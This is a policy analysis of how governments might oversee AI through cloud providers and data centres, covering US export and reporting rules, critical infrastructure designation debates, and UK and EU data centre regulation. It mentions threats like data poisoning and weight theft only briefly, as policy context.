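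Identity checks are difficult because a determined customer can fake many of the names, payment details and internet addresses that providers already collect. For the few customers who want enough chips to train a frontier model, Heim and colleagues recommend checks closer to those banks run on high-risk clients. The provider would find out who ultimately owns the company, possibly by commissioning an intelligence report, and check the owners against government lists. It would also have to make sure that resellers did the same, because a banned company could otherwise rent through one.

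Verification goes further, because the provider has to check what the customer says it is doing. Suppose Tern's developer declares that it is training five small models, which it does not have to report to the government. The provider compares that with its records of which chips worked together and for how long. If the chips appear to have worked on a single large run, the provider asks for an explanation, and it refers the case to the regulator if the answer is unconvincing. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise large-scale training from data they already hold, but would need access to a developer's code to tell whether it ran a particular safety test.

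The last step is to withhold service. The law could forbid a provider from supplying enough chips for a very large run until the customer proved that it had notified the government. If a violation was discovered later, the provider could reduce the customer's chips, pause the job or close the account. But a provider that cannot see which model is running may have to stop everything on the account, including the copy of Tern that sorts a hospital's messages.

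This works differently for a developer that owns its data centres, because there is no separate cloud provider to ask. Heim and colleagues would treat the part of the company that runs the computers as a cloud provider, with the same duties. Belfield suggests using chip sales instead. A government could let a company accumulate very large numbers of advanced chips only if the company accepted oversight of what it trained on them.

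### The 2023 executive order

The United States tried a mild version of this. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and say how they protected the models. The order also called for the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, because a small specialised model might still help someone make a weapon.

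Owners had to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second if the network between the machines was faster than 100 gigabits per second. Tern's chips have a combined speed of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, only a fifth of the reporting threshold, but they could still complete a reportable training run in about 145 days.

A developer could therefore have trained a reportable model on a cluster that nobody had to report. The developer would still have broken the law by not reporting the training run, but the register wouldn't have helped officials catch it. Heim and colleagues acknowledged at the time that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of frontier training, and that the order included no way to check developers' reports.

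The order's requirements for cloud providers covered only foreign customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers, and foreign companies reselling their services, to run customer identification programmes. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, and report any that trained a large model with potential for malicious use. Critics thought that checking them all would threaten privacy and drive business to foreign competitors while doing little about cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted to check far fewer customers, only those using frontier amounts of compute, but to include Americans.

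President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties. The proposed identification rule seems never to have become binding. *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny*, a June 2026 survey by the law firm Morgan Lewis, mentions no general duty to identify foreign cloud customers, although it advises operators to monitor what their customers do.

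The order did not last long enough to show whether reporting makes anyone safer. It also did not test the argument for governing AI through data centres, because companies had to describe their own activities and no supplier was yet checking American developers' reports.

### The new rule on renting chips abroad

American policy on cloud customers has since developed through export controls. The government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could apparently rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

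In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to stop this with a rule that it said would keep companies from getting round chip restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already applies while the government collects comments until January.

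The rule applies when a foreign data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips for that purpose needs a licence. If a data centre already has the chips and later takes on such a customer, its operator needs one too. Data centres that were serving these customers before the rule appeared have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

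The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. That is less than a hundredth of the 2023 order's threshold for clusters. At Tern's rate of use, 750 similar chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the chips they rent. For example, it would cover a Chinese drug company renting 800 chips in Malaysia to study proteins. The main exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops.

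Exporters are responsible for much of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that they are expected to obtain records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses, the exporter has to resolve the doubt this raises before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), also from a law firm, adds that the rule covers a permitted customer that trains or provides models for a restricted company. A data centre operator may therefore have to find out whom its customers are working for.

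This is the closest that American law has come to the scheme in *Governing Through the Cloud*, and it shows that a government can attach conditions to chips long after they have left the country. Its purpose is different, though. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the government's reasons as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance. The rule applies because of the customer's nationality, regardless of what the customer trains. It therefore places no obligations on an American company training a dangerous model in Texas, but the drug company in Malaysia needs the operator that rents it computing power to have a licence.

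The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sent the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over remote access. In December 2025, Senator McCormick's office (2025) promoted the Senate version by arguing that BIS had no authority to require licences for foreign companies to train AI remotely on American chips. BIS now says a 2023 rule already made some of these rentals illegal.

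The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again. Even if it becomes law, it will settle only whether the government may control remote access to chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a research brief that favours the bill, argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

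### Should companies police their customers?

Many people dislike the idea of a private company investigating its customers for the state. Heim and colleagues reply that governments already ask this of other industries. Banks check clients' identities and look for money laundering, and airlines check passengers and refuse to board some of them. Cloud providers already have legal duties concerning images of child sexual abuse. There are also far fewer large AI clusters than bank accounts, so the checks need not affect ordinary users.

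The comparison with banks is fair for identity checks and record keeping, but less reassuring about decisions to cut someone off. A company that faces a large fine for serving a prohibited customer, and no penalty for refusing a legitimate one, will refuse too many. NVIDIA already sets its own restrictions. NDTV Profit reports that the company will no longer sell chips to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. WilmerHale describes an older licensing rule with the same threshold, which applies when a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. But NVIDIA's policy affects every sale to such a buyer, including chips that the buyer intends to rent to non-Chinese customers.

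Foreign customers have a further reason to worry, because a provider's home government may be able to obtain its records. Heim and colleagues mention that in 2022 American authorities used surveillance law to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European developer might reasonably hesitate to give an American cloud provider details of its next training run. A central file of such reports would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting them would know a great deal about who was ahead in AI, and that a leaked report could spread the techniques the regulator was trying to control.

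Legislators could answer much of this objection by dividing the work between the provider and a public authority. The provider would identify very large customers, keep records and report well-founded suspicions. The authority would decide whether to stop a run, and the customer could appeal. Heim and colleagues favour an appeal process and say that new law would be needed before American providers could take on the enforcement role. The provider would still have some discretion, because it would have to decide which suspicions are well founded.

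### Cloud providers that build their own models

A more serious difficulty is that the largest cloud providers also develop AI or own stakes in companies that do. A provider that checked a rival's training runs would learn their size and start dates, and might guess when the rival's next model was due. It could also delay the runs by finding fault with the rival's paperwork. A law could require the provider to separate its compliance staff from its AI researchers and forbid commercial use of the compliance records, but a customer would have trouble proving a breach.

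Heim and colleagues worry more about providers being too lenient. When they wrote, OpenAI had close financial ties to Microsoft, and Anthropic to Amazon. A provider in that position profits from its partner's progress and has a strong incentive to overlook a false report. The US Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, although its concern was competition. Heim and colleagues suggest outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, licences for providers and, in some cases, limits on the partnerships.

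Cloud providers sometimes raise concerns about a company despite having financial ties to it. Amazon's researchers reportedly raised the alarm about Fable 5, and Amazon is both one of Anthropic's cloud providers and a competitor in selling AI. But Amazon could not have found the problem in its billing records.

The arrangement is therefore weakest for frontier development, where its supporters most want it to work. A cloud provider can be a useful check on an independent start-up that rents 20,000 chips, but much frontier development takes place inside the large cloud companies or with their close partners. In those cases a regulator would need other evidence, such as chip makers' sales records or its own inspections, to know whether a provider's report was true.

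## The view that AI data centres should be critical infrastructure, and the American debate over it

People who want AI data centres to count as critical infrastructure usually worry that the centres will fail or come under attack, and that hospitals, banks and government offices will lose services they rely on. Supporters of compute governance, by contrast, want to use data centres to find or stop dangerous AI. In the United States, the debate is largely about whether to expand the federal government's list of 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Several groups want AI, or the buildings that run it, to become the seventeenth.

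### How a sector gets on the list

Congress has defined critical infrastructure, but presidents have decided which sectors to recognise. The current list is in President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 (2024), which gives each sector a lead agency. The sectors include energy, water, health care, communications and information technology. President Trump put the memorandum under review, but *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report by the American Security Project, a think tank, still treated it as the governing framework. Trump could add AI to the list by amending or replacing the memorandum, and Congress could do so by statute.

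One service can depend on several sectors. Tern's hospital group belongs to the health care sector, which the Department of Health and Human Services leads. The Department of Energy leads on the electricity that Tern's data centre uses, and the Environmental Protection Agency on any mains water that cools it. CISA leads on both communications and information technology. According to Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral who gave written testimony to a House subcommittee, data centres and cloud infrastructure fall partly under each of those two sectors. Data centres are therefore already on the list, but not as a separate sector.

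In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the sectors and recommend any additions. CISA responded with four tests, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses to make its case for AI:

1. The sector's assets, systems or networks provide a common function to the economy, government or society.
2. Disrupting them would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
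3. Existing laws and institutions do not adequately manage the risks across the sector.
4. The sector would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that comes with designation.

The tests are a guide for officials. A sector that passes all four still needs a president or Congress to designate it.

### What designation would bring

A designated sector has a lead agency and a risk plan, and usually a council through which its companies deal with the government. CISA offers free scanning and advice, and CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists threat intelligence and assistance after an attack as further benefits. Designation also affects which companies agencies help first when they can't help everyone.

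Some of these benefits have been smaller in practice than they sound. Companies are reluctant to discuss their weaknesses in front of competitors and officials without legal protection, which the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council used to provide. The Department of Homeland Security disbanded that council in March 2025, and Montgomery describes industry leaders cancelling meetings and withholding findings afterwards. The department started a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. The government's plans are also old. It last completed a national infrastructure protection plan in 2013, and the latest public communications plan Montgomery could find dates from 2015, before large language models existed.

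As with election systems, designation would not by itself require a data centre to hire guards or install a generator. The American Security Project suggests that no federal rule requires background checks on AI data centre staff because data centres are not a sector of their own. That is doubtful, since the binding rules in other sectors mostly come from laws separate from the designation. ARI is more careful on this point, and asks Congress to let the executive set security baselines and to have CISA create a task force that would audit data centres and help write enforceable standards.

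Incident reporting comes closest to an automatic duty. Once a final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require the companies that the rule covers to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The American Security Project still called these requirements "forthcoming" in June 2026, more than two years after the government proposed them.

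The American Security Project argues that without designation, CISA could not tailor the reporting rules to data centres. But CIRCIA applies to companies in the existing sectors, so a large operator that counts as an information technology company may have to report anyway. The law also covers only cyber incidents, so it would do little about physical break-ins, which the think tank says companies rarely report. It probably would not apply when a company breaks its own network by mistake, either.

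### Protecting the models or keeping the computers running

ARI wants the president to designate as critical infrastructure everything whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI. This sector would include chip designers and factories, AI data centres, developers and their model weights, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. It would also include the power plants on data centre sites and the cables that link AI data centres to one another. Of the companies involved in sorting a patient's message, only the hospital group would clearly be outside the sector.

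ARI draws the sector so widely because it is worried about attacks on the models as well as the buildings. An attacker might corrupt the training data, steal the weights, or copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers (distillation). Since a few models underlie many products, a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped them from running. The incident shows how far a compromised AI product can reach, but the compromised version spread through an ordinary software marketplace, so better security at a data centre would not have stopped it.

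The American Security Project wants to designate only AI data centres as critical infrastructure, with CISA in charge. Its main concern is "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep working through attacks and accidents. It counts more than 440 uses of AI in the public sector where the output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on people or national security.

Keeping those uses running requires spare computers as well as guards. The report describes sites that duplicate all their power, cooling and AI hardware, and backup sites hundreds of miles away. But it says only about 1% of data centre capacity is available, so a service that loses its building may have no other place to run. Adding data centres to the federal list of critical infrastructure would not create spare accelerators, so the American Security Project also asks for faster permits and more electricity.

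Its rule for choosing data centres fits this aim badly. To focus on the largest sites, it would use the threshold in Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on building permits that covers data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. A 500-megawatt training cluster with no outside users would qualify, but Tern's 30-megawatt site would not, even if every hospital in a state relied on it.

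### What the witnesses asked for

The House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee considered the question on 29 April 2026. Its chairman, Andy Ogles, complained in his opening remarks that under the current system it is unclear which agency should understand the risks to data centres or lead the response to an attack.

None of the four witnesses asked in writing for a separate data centre sector. Visner (2026), who chairs the space industry's threat-sharing centre, wrote about satellites and mentioned data centres only as something companies may one day put in orbit. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade association, wanted closer cooperation with CISA and warned against adding overlapping supply chain requirements. Scott Algeier, who runs the information technology industry's equivalent of Visner's centre, thought the proposed CIRCIA rule was so broad that CISA would receive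 more reports than it could process. He also wrote that CISA had been trying to learn how data centres and other infrastructure depend on each other, and wanted to meet his data centre members. The meetings had not happened because a government shutdown had sent the CISA team home.

Montgomery came closest in his written testimony. He asked Congress to make CISA explain where data centres and cloud infrastructure fit in the existing sectors, so that Congress could judge whether they need stronger support. The only new sector he requested was for space systems.

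The witnesses went further when they spoke. CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports that Montgomery suggested a single sector for data centres and cloud providers, and that Visner agreed. Mayer saw a benefit in a separate coordinating council, a forum for companies that could be less than a full sector. According to CyberScoop, Algeier took no position on a new designation, but MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that all four agreed when Representative Vince Fong asked whether Congress should copy Britain's separate designations for data centres, space and telecommunications. Both outlets quote Algeier saying that data centres are already part of critical infrastructure discussions, which sounds more like a reason to leave the list of sectors unchanged.

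Montgomery's spoken suggestion is still a serious proposal. The ARI and American Security Project proposals both start with AI, while Montgomery's sector would include the ordinary computing that banks, airlines and shops rent from the same companies. The two best-known data centre failures of the past fourteen months suggest that most of the present danger lies in this ordinary computing.

### The Amazon outage and the Iranian strikes

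In October 2025 a fault hit the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find one another by name, in one region of Amazon Web Services. A region is a group of data centres in the same part of the world. The computers were still there, but other machines could not find the services they needed. Montgomery lists Venmo, Coinbase, Snapchat, AT&T, Delta Air Lines, Signal and Zoom among those affected, along with some global banks. The outage lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. Montgomery blames a simple misconfiguration and argues that sabotage would have caused a longer and worse disruption. He also notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the market.

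The second failure came on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the Gulf. The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres capable of running AI. It counts three sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, while Montgomery counts two. CyberScoop says the drones targeted two data centres and that a third, in Bahrain, was also hit. Iran said it wanted to find out how the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work.

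According to Montgomery, one strike did little to disrupt services, but the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi unable to use transport, food delivery and financial services. He regards the strikes as a failed attempt to weaken the American military, but he has no doubt that Russia and China are watching.

These events are strong evidence that societies depend on cloud computing, but much weaker evidence that they depend on AI. Payment and taxi apps need databases, logins and maps, and they ran in cloud data centres long before anyone added language models to them. If the drones had destroyed only Amazon's AI accelerators, most of these services would probably have kept working, perhaps with poorer fraud checks or no chatbot. Neither Montgomery nor the American Security Project names a service that failed because it lost access to an AI model.

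This is a problem for both AI proposals. ARI's definition covers only organisations and facilities whose primary purpose is AI, so the ordinary servers behind the October outage might fall outside its sector. The American Security Project's threshold counts only new power for AI. A government trying to prevent a repeat of either event would do better to start with Montgomery's combined sector.

Dependence on AI may still be growing before any outage reveals it. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. It also cites press reports that American forces used AI to select targets in real time during operations in Iran. The survey shows only that AI is widely used, since people can often do without a tool they use every day. The military example is more worrying because a commander may have no time to switch back to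 an older method. To measure dependence, an agency would need to know what an organisation does when its AI stops working and how long it can keep operating.

### CISA's tests applied to three kinds of site

CISA wrote its tests for whole sectors, but one can still use them to judge which data centres have the best claim to be critical infrastructure, by imagining a sector made up entirely of one kind of site. Examples include a cluster that trains frontier models, a site that runs Tern for hospitals, and a general cloud region like the one that failed in October 2025.

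A cloud region easily passes the common-function test, because thousands of organisations use it to store data and run software. The hospital site also passes if many similar sites handle requests for organisations that no longer do the work themselves. A training cluster mostly serves the company that controls it, so few outsiders would notice if it stopped tomorrow, even though its next model may be very important in a year.

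A disruption to the cloud region is also the most likely to be debilitating. Less than a day's disruption in one region affected banks, phone companies and an airline, so a week's could plausibly do national damage. An outage at the hospital site would be a local problem if Tern sorts messages for one hospital group and nurses can go back to reading them in the order they arrive. It would be a national problem if half the country's hospitals used Tern and had cut the staff who used to sort messages.

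The same test, which is based on disruption, gives an odd result for the training cluster. The worst thing likely to happen there is theft of the weights, but the cluster would still work after a thief copied them, so the strongest reason to guard it hardly counts towards designating it. Sabotage fits the test better, because a model that someone had secretly corrupted could carry faults into every product built on it.

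A training cluster can also do damage through its demand for electricity. ARI warns that if large data centres suddenly disconnect during a grid disturbance, the drop in demand can destabilise a whole region's power. The American Security Project reports that data centres have already disconnected unexpectedly from the grids serving Texas and the eastern United States. But it adds that this led to changes in how large data centres are modelled, monitored and connected, so existing energy institutions seem to be addressing at least part of the problem.

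The training cluster has the strongest case on the third test, whether there is a gap in existing rules. California requires large developers to describe how they secure their weights, but it sets no standard for the building, and there is no general federal one. Cloud regions already fall under two sectors. FedRAMP, a federal security programme, also sets physical security and backup requirements for government systems on commercial clouds. These requirements do not cover private customers' systems, even if the customer runs a power station or a waterworks. The hospital site might therefore have to meet federal requirements for its work for a veterans' hospital, but not for the same work for a private hospital.

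All three could benefit from coordination, the fourth test, but they may not need designation to get it. Developers of frontier models need intelligence about foreign spies that they cannot collect themselves, but the White House had already told agencies in April 2026 to share information with companies about foreign distillation campaigns, without first creating a sector. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, so officials can also bring most of the industry together at short notice. The hospital site may benefit most, because a hospital may not know which building runs Tern, or how many other hospitals would be looking for a replacement on the same afternoon, and a federal agency could find out.

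ARI's combined sector passes the tests more easily than any of these sites would alone, because the consequences of failure come mainly from the cloud and the sites that serve users, while the clearest gap in the rules concerns the theft of weights from developers. There is nothing wrong with combining them, since existing sectors also contain very different businesses. But the case for protecting one part of the AI industry does not automatically extend to the rest, and CISA would still have to decide which parts to protect first.

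### The case against a seventeenth sector

The simplest objection is that the change would be small. CISA already leads both sectors that include data centres, and it would remain in charge under the American Security Project's plan. Data centres would gain their own plan and council, which could be useful because the industry has changed far more than the official plans have. But the government could achieve much of this without a new sector by making data centres a subsector of an existing one, as it did in 2017 when it made election systems a subsector of government facilities.

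Proposals to give other industries their own sectors have already failed. CISA proposed evaluating two candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, which covers industries based on biotechnology. In 2023, a group that continues the work of a congressional cybersecurity commission recommended designating space, arguing that adversaries had attacked satellites and that other sectors depend on them. President Biden's 2024 memorandum added neither candidate. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough. Some experts were also disappointed that the memorandum did not create a cloud computing sector.

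ARI replies that AI is different because space systems already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission, while no comparable authority covers AI. It also argues that data poisoning, weight theft and distillation have no parallel in other sectors. This reply answers the objection about the bioeconomy well but is less convincing on space. Officials rejected a space sector, saying that space was spread across the other sectors, and ARI itself describes AI as interwoven with public and private services. Montgomery's argument about space is a better reply. He argues that when something is spread across many sectors, no single agency sees all the risks, which is a reason to put one in charge.

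Choosing that agency could take years. ARI's report leaves the choice open, but its co-author Jessica Maksimov told CyberScoop that CISA makes the most sense because it already works across departments. In the same article, Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, predicts that agencies will fight over the role, as they long have over responsibility for space. The Commerce and Treasury departments have become more prominent in AI policy under President Trump, and both might object to CISA leading a sector that includes chip makers and model developers. A sector limited to data centres and cloud providers would cause less conflict, since CISA already handles most of it.

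Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to become critical infrastructure eventually. But he told CyberScoop that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling AI companies to behave like them would not settle much.

### The administration's position

The Trump administration has shown more interest in particular companies and assets than in new sectors. GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA has begun to shift its focus from broad sectors to what its acting director, Nick Andersen, calls the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. He had already argued in March 2026 that working relationships should decide which agency takes the lead, according to CyberScoop's *CISA official advises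 agencies not to get too hung up*. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports that in May he described plans to prioritise particular operators and write joint action plans with them. The main aim would be quick recovery, since he does not expect to prevent every attack.

ANCHOR-CI suits this approach. CyberScoop reports that it lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, so he could add Tern's developer or its cloud provider without waiting for the president to create a sector. In February, CyberScoop reported that Andersen had also discussed plans for an AI information-sharing centre. Together, ANCHOR-CI and the centre could provide some of the coordination that ARI wants from designation.

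The administration has other ways to regulate the equipment that data centres depend on. An executive order of 26 August 2026 lets the Department of Energy ban or set conditions on certain foreign-made electrical equipment for the high-voltage grid. Unlike a sector designation, this order can lead directly to binding restrictions. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) predicts that the resulting rules will affect some data centre operators.

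In October CISA, which is rebuilding after staff cuts, published a strategy that sets a year-long timetable for reviewing its services (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). On 26 November the White House announced a coordinated effort to protect critical infrastructure, which includes modernising federal systems (*President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

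Designating only the most vital assets, rather than all of AI, would let CISA include a cloud region that half the country's banks use and leave out a training cluster whose failure would hurt only its owner. But the government has made lists of vital assets before, and they grew too long to be useful. To do better this time, CISA will have to learn which services depend on which data centres, and that work stopped when its staff were sent home.

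## How data centres are regulated as essential services in Britain, the EU and Australia

American officials are still debating whether to designate data centres as critical infrastructure. Britain did so in 2024 and is close to adding legal duties, while the EU and Australia already have laws that impose some. Britain selects which data centres to regulate mainly by their electrical power, the EU by the size of the company, and Australia by who the customers are.

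### Britain's 2024 designation

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, its first new designation since space and defence in 2015. Ministers could do this without an Act of Parliament. Like the American designation of election systems, it gave operators help but imposed no new duties. The government promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats to data centres, give operators priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and coordinate with the emergency services in a crisis.

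The designation, which the UK government says put data centres on an equal footing with water and energy, gave them the same support but not the same legal duties. Large water and energy companies have had legal duties to secure their computer systems since the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. Those regulations also cover cloud computing, so the cloud provider that rents chips to Tern's developer may have to report a serious outage. The company that runs the building does not, even if its cooling caused the outage.

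The government's main argument for closing the gap is that the industry is concentrated. Ten operators earn 80% of its revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity, and 62% of large British businesses rely on data centre services. The government estimates that outages cost the industry a few billion pounds a year. None of these figures separates AI from other computing.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

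The duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would amend the 2018 regulations to make data centres an "essential service". The Bill was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Business Quarter reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December.

After the Bill becomes law, ministers must still bring the data centre duties into force through secondary legislation (detailed law made under an Act). According to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026), the government plans to introduce the duties in phases and consult on technical thresholds. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, expects them to have real effect around 2028.

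The scheme below follows the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) as the government introduced it. Parliament has been amending the bill since.

Under the Bill, a company provides a "data centre service" if it provides a physical structure with space for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, along with supporting infrastructure such as power, cooling or security. The duties therefore fall on whoever provides the building and its supporting infrastructure, which in Tern's case is the data centre operator. A structure can be part of a building or a group of buildings, so an operator could not easily avoid the duties by splitting a site into small buildings. Gowling WLG notes that the definition excludes small server rooms. The Bill also exempts data centres that the intelligence agencies run, and commercial services for the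 government to the extent that they handle secret or top secret information.

The duties apply to data centres with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if the data centre serves only its owner's business. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, as Tern's do, these thresholds equal about 670 and 6,700 chips. Any site that could train a frontier model on its own would easily exceed both thresholds, but so would many sites that only host websites and company email.

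The Bill measures a data centre by the maximum power available for its IT equipment. The government's factsheet instead refers to the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation, which could be much lower in a half-empty building. The Bill's wording would prevail, so a new 12-megawatt site would probably come under the law before it is full of equipment.

In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan called capacity a proxy for a data centre's importance, and said that the Bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover small data centres that essential services depend on. Baroness Kidron was not satisfied with the thresholds, and one of her amendments in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) would have let Ofcom, the communications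 regulator, include a data centre of any size if an incident there would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. The 2018 regulations already let regulators designate some operators below a threshold, and the Bill refers to that power in setting out data centres' duties. Her amendment would have made the test clearer and required Ofcom to consider who the customers are.

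An operator has three months to register with the regulator, giving its name, its registered or principal office, its directors' names and its contact details. This is much less than supporters of compute governance want from a register. The Bill doesn't require the operator to list its chips or tenants, or to give the site's address if that differs from the company's office. Ministers could require other information later.

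**Security measures.** Operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the computer systems that the data centre service relies on, including cooling controls and door locks, and to limit the effects of incidents. Tenants are mostly responsible for their own machines, though the site's physical security protects those too. Secondary legislation and a code of practice will supply the detail, so it is not yet clear how much backup power a site will need. A law firm's briefing on Mondaq suggests that operators start by rehearsing the switch to backup systems and identifying which parts of a site they could isolate during an attack.

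**Incident reports.** The operator must send a short notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a full one within 72 hours. It sends both to the regulator and copies them to the NCSC, which serves as the national computer security incident response team. The operator must then find out which British customers the incident is likely to harm and tell them.

The test for a reportable incident is unusually broad for data centres because it includes events that "could have had" a significant impact, so a near miss can count. The government will define "significant" later. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed removing the words "could have had". Operators would then have fewer false alarms to report, but the regulator might not learn, for example, that the same model of backup generator had nearly failed at six sites. The test for other regulated services was originally narrower, but Howse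 (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government had moved to broaden it.

The Bill as introduced made Ofcom and the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology joint regulators. Ofcom would handle day-to-day regulation, with powers to demand information, enter and inspect sites, interview staff and impose fines. The Secretary of State would set priorities, issue the code of practice and make the detailed regulations, and could also give companies directions on national security grounds. The Secretary of State's department no longer exists. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over the Bill.

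According to Mondaq's briefing, the maximum fine for more serious failures, such as inadequate security or a missed report, is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For less serious failures, it is £10 million or 2%. For a more serious failure, an operator with a turnover of £200 million could be fined up to £17 million, and one with a turnover of £1 billion up to £40 million. Ofcom could also fine a company for each day that a breach continues.

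A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if it directly supplies the operator of an essential service and a failure at the company could disrupt that service and seriously affect the economy or daily life. The regulator would have to consider whether the operator could buy from someone else, and whether the operator's own duties were enough to manage the risk. Mondaq's examples are firms that provide data centres with specialist cooling, power management or security.

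This power might also reach an AI developer. NHS trusts already count as essential services, so if many of them bought Tern directly from its developer and could not replace it quickly, the health regulator might be able to designate the developer. It would do so because the hospitals depend on Tern, as a data centre might depend on a cooling firm. The developer would then have to keep the service secure and available. But if the hospitals bought Tern through a software company, the power would not cover the developer, because it would not be their direct supplier. The same limit weakens Narayan's answer about small data centres, because a hospital's software supplier may rent from a cloud provider that rents from the data centre.

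### The EU's two directives

Gowling WLG says the British Bill reflects the key elements of NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive. A directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws. The deadline for passing those laws was October 2024, but France has still not passed its own. ChannelNews' *L'Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that the National Assembly passed the French bill on 17 November 2026 by 464 votes to 64, and that a joint committee of both chambers must now agree on a text. The government expects the law to cover more than 18,000 companies.

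The EU's NIS2 directive lists data centre services as part of digital infrastructure, with no megawatt threshold. It generally covers providers with at least 50 staff, or with more than €10 million in both turnover and assets, so a large company is covered even if its data centre is tiny. A recital excludes data centres that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. A developer that trains models only for itself in its own data centre may therefore fall outside the data centre rules, whatever its size, although NIS2 might cover it for another service it sells.

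Providers must manage risks of every kind, including fire, power failure and theft. A 2024 EU regulation sets technical requirements for data centres and some other digital services, covering ventilation, air conditioning and access to the building. It also defines which incidents a data centre provider must report, including a complete loss of service, reduced availability for more than an hour, and a breach of physical access. The provider must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Reporting a near miss is voluntary.

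The maximum fine for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and France's bill would set its cap at that level. The French deputies also want company directors to approve and oversee security measures for the whole supply chain, which could make directors liable for a badly chosen cooling contractor.

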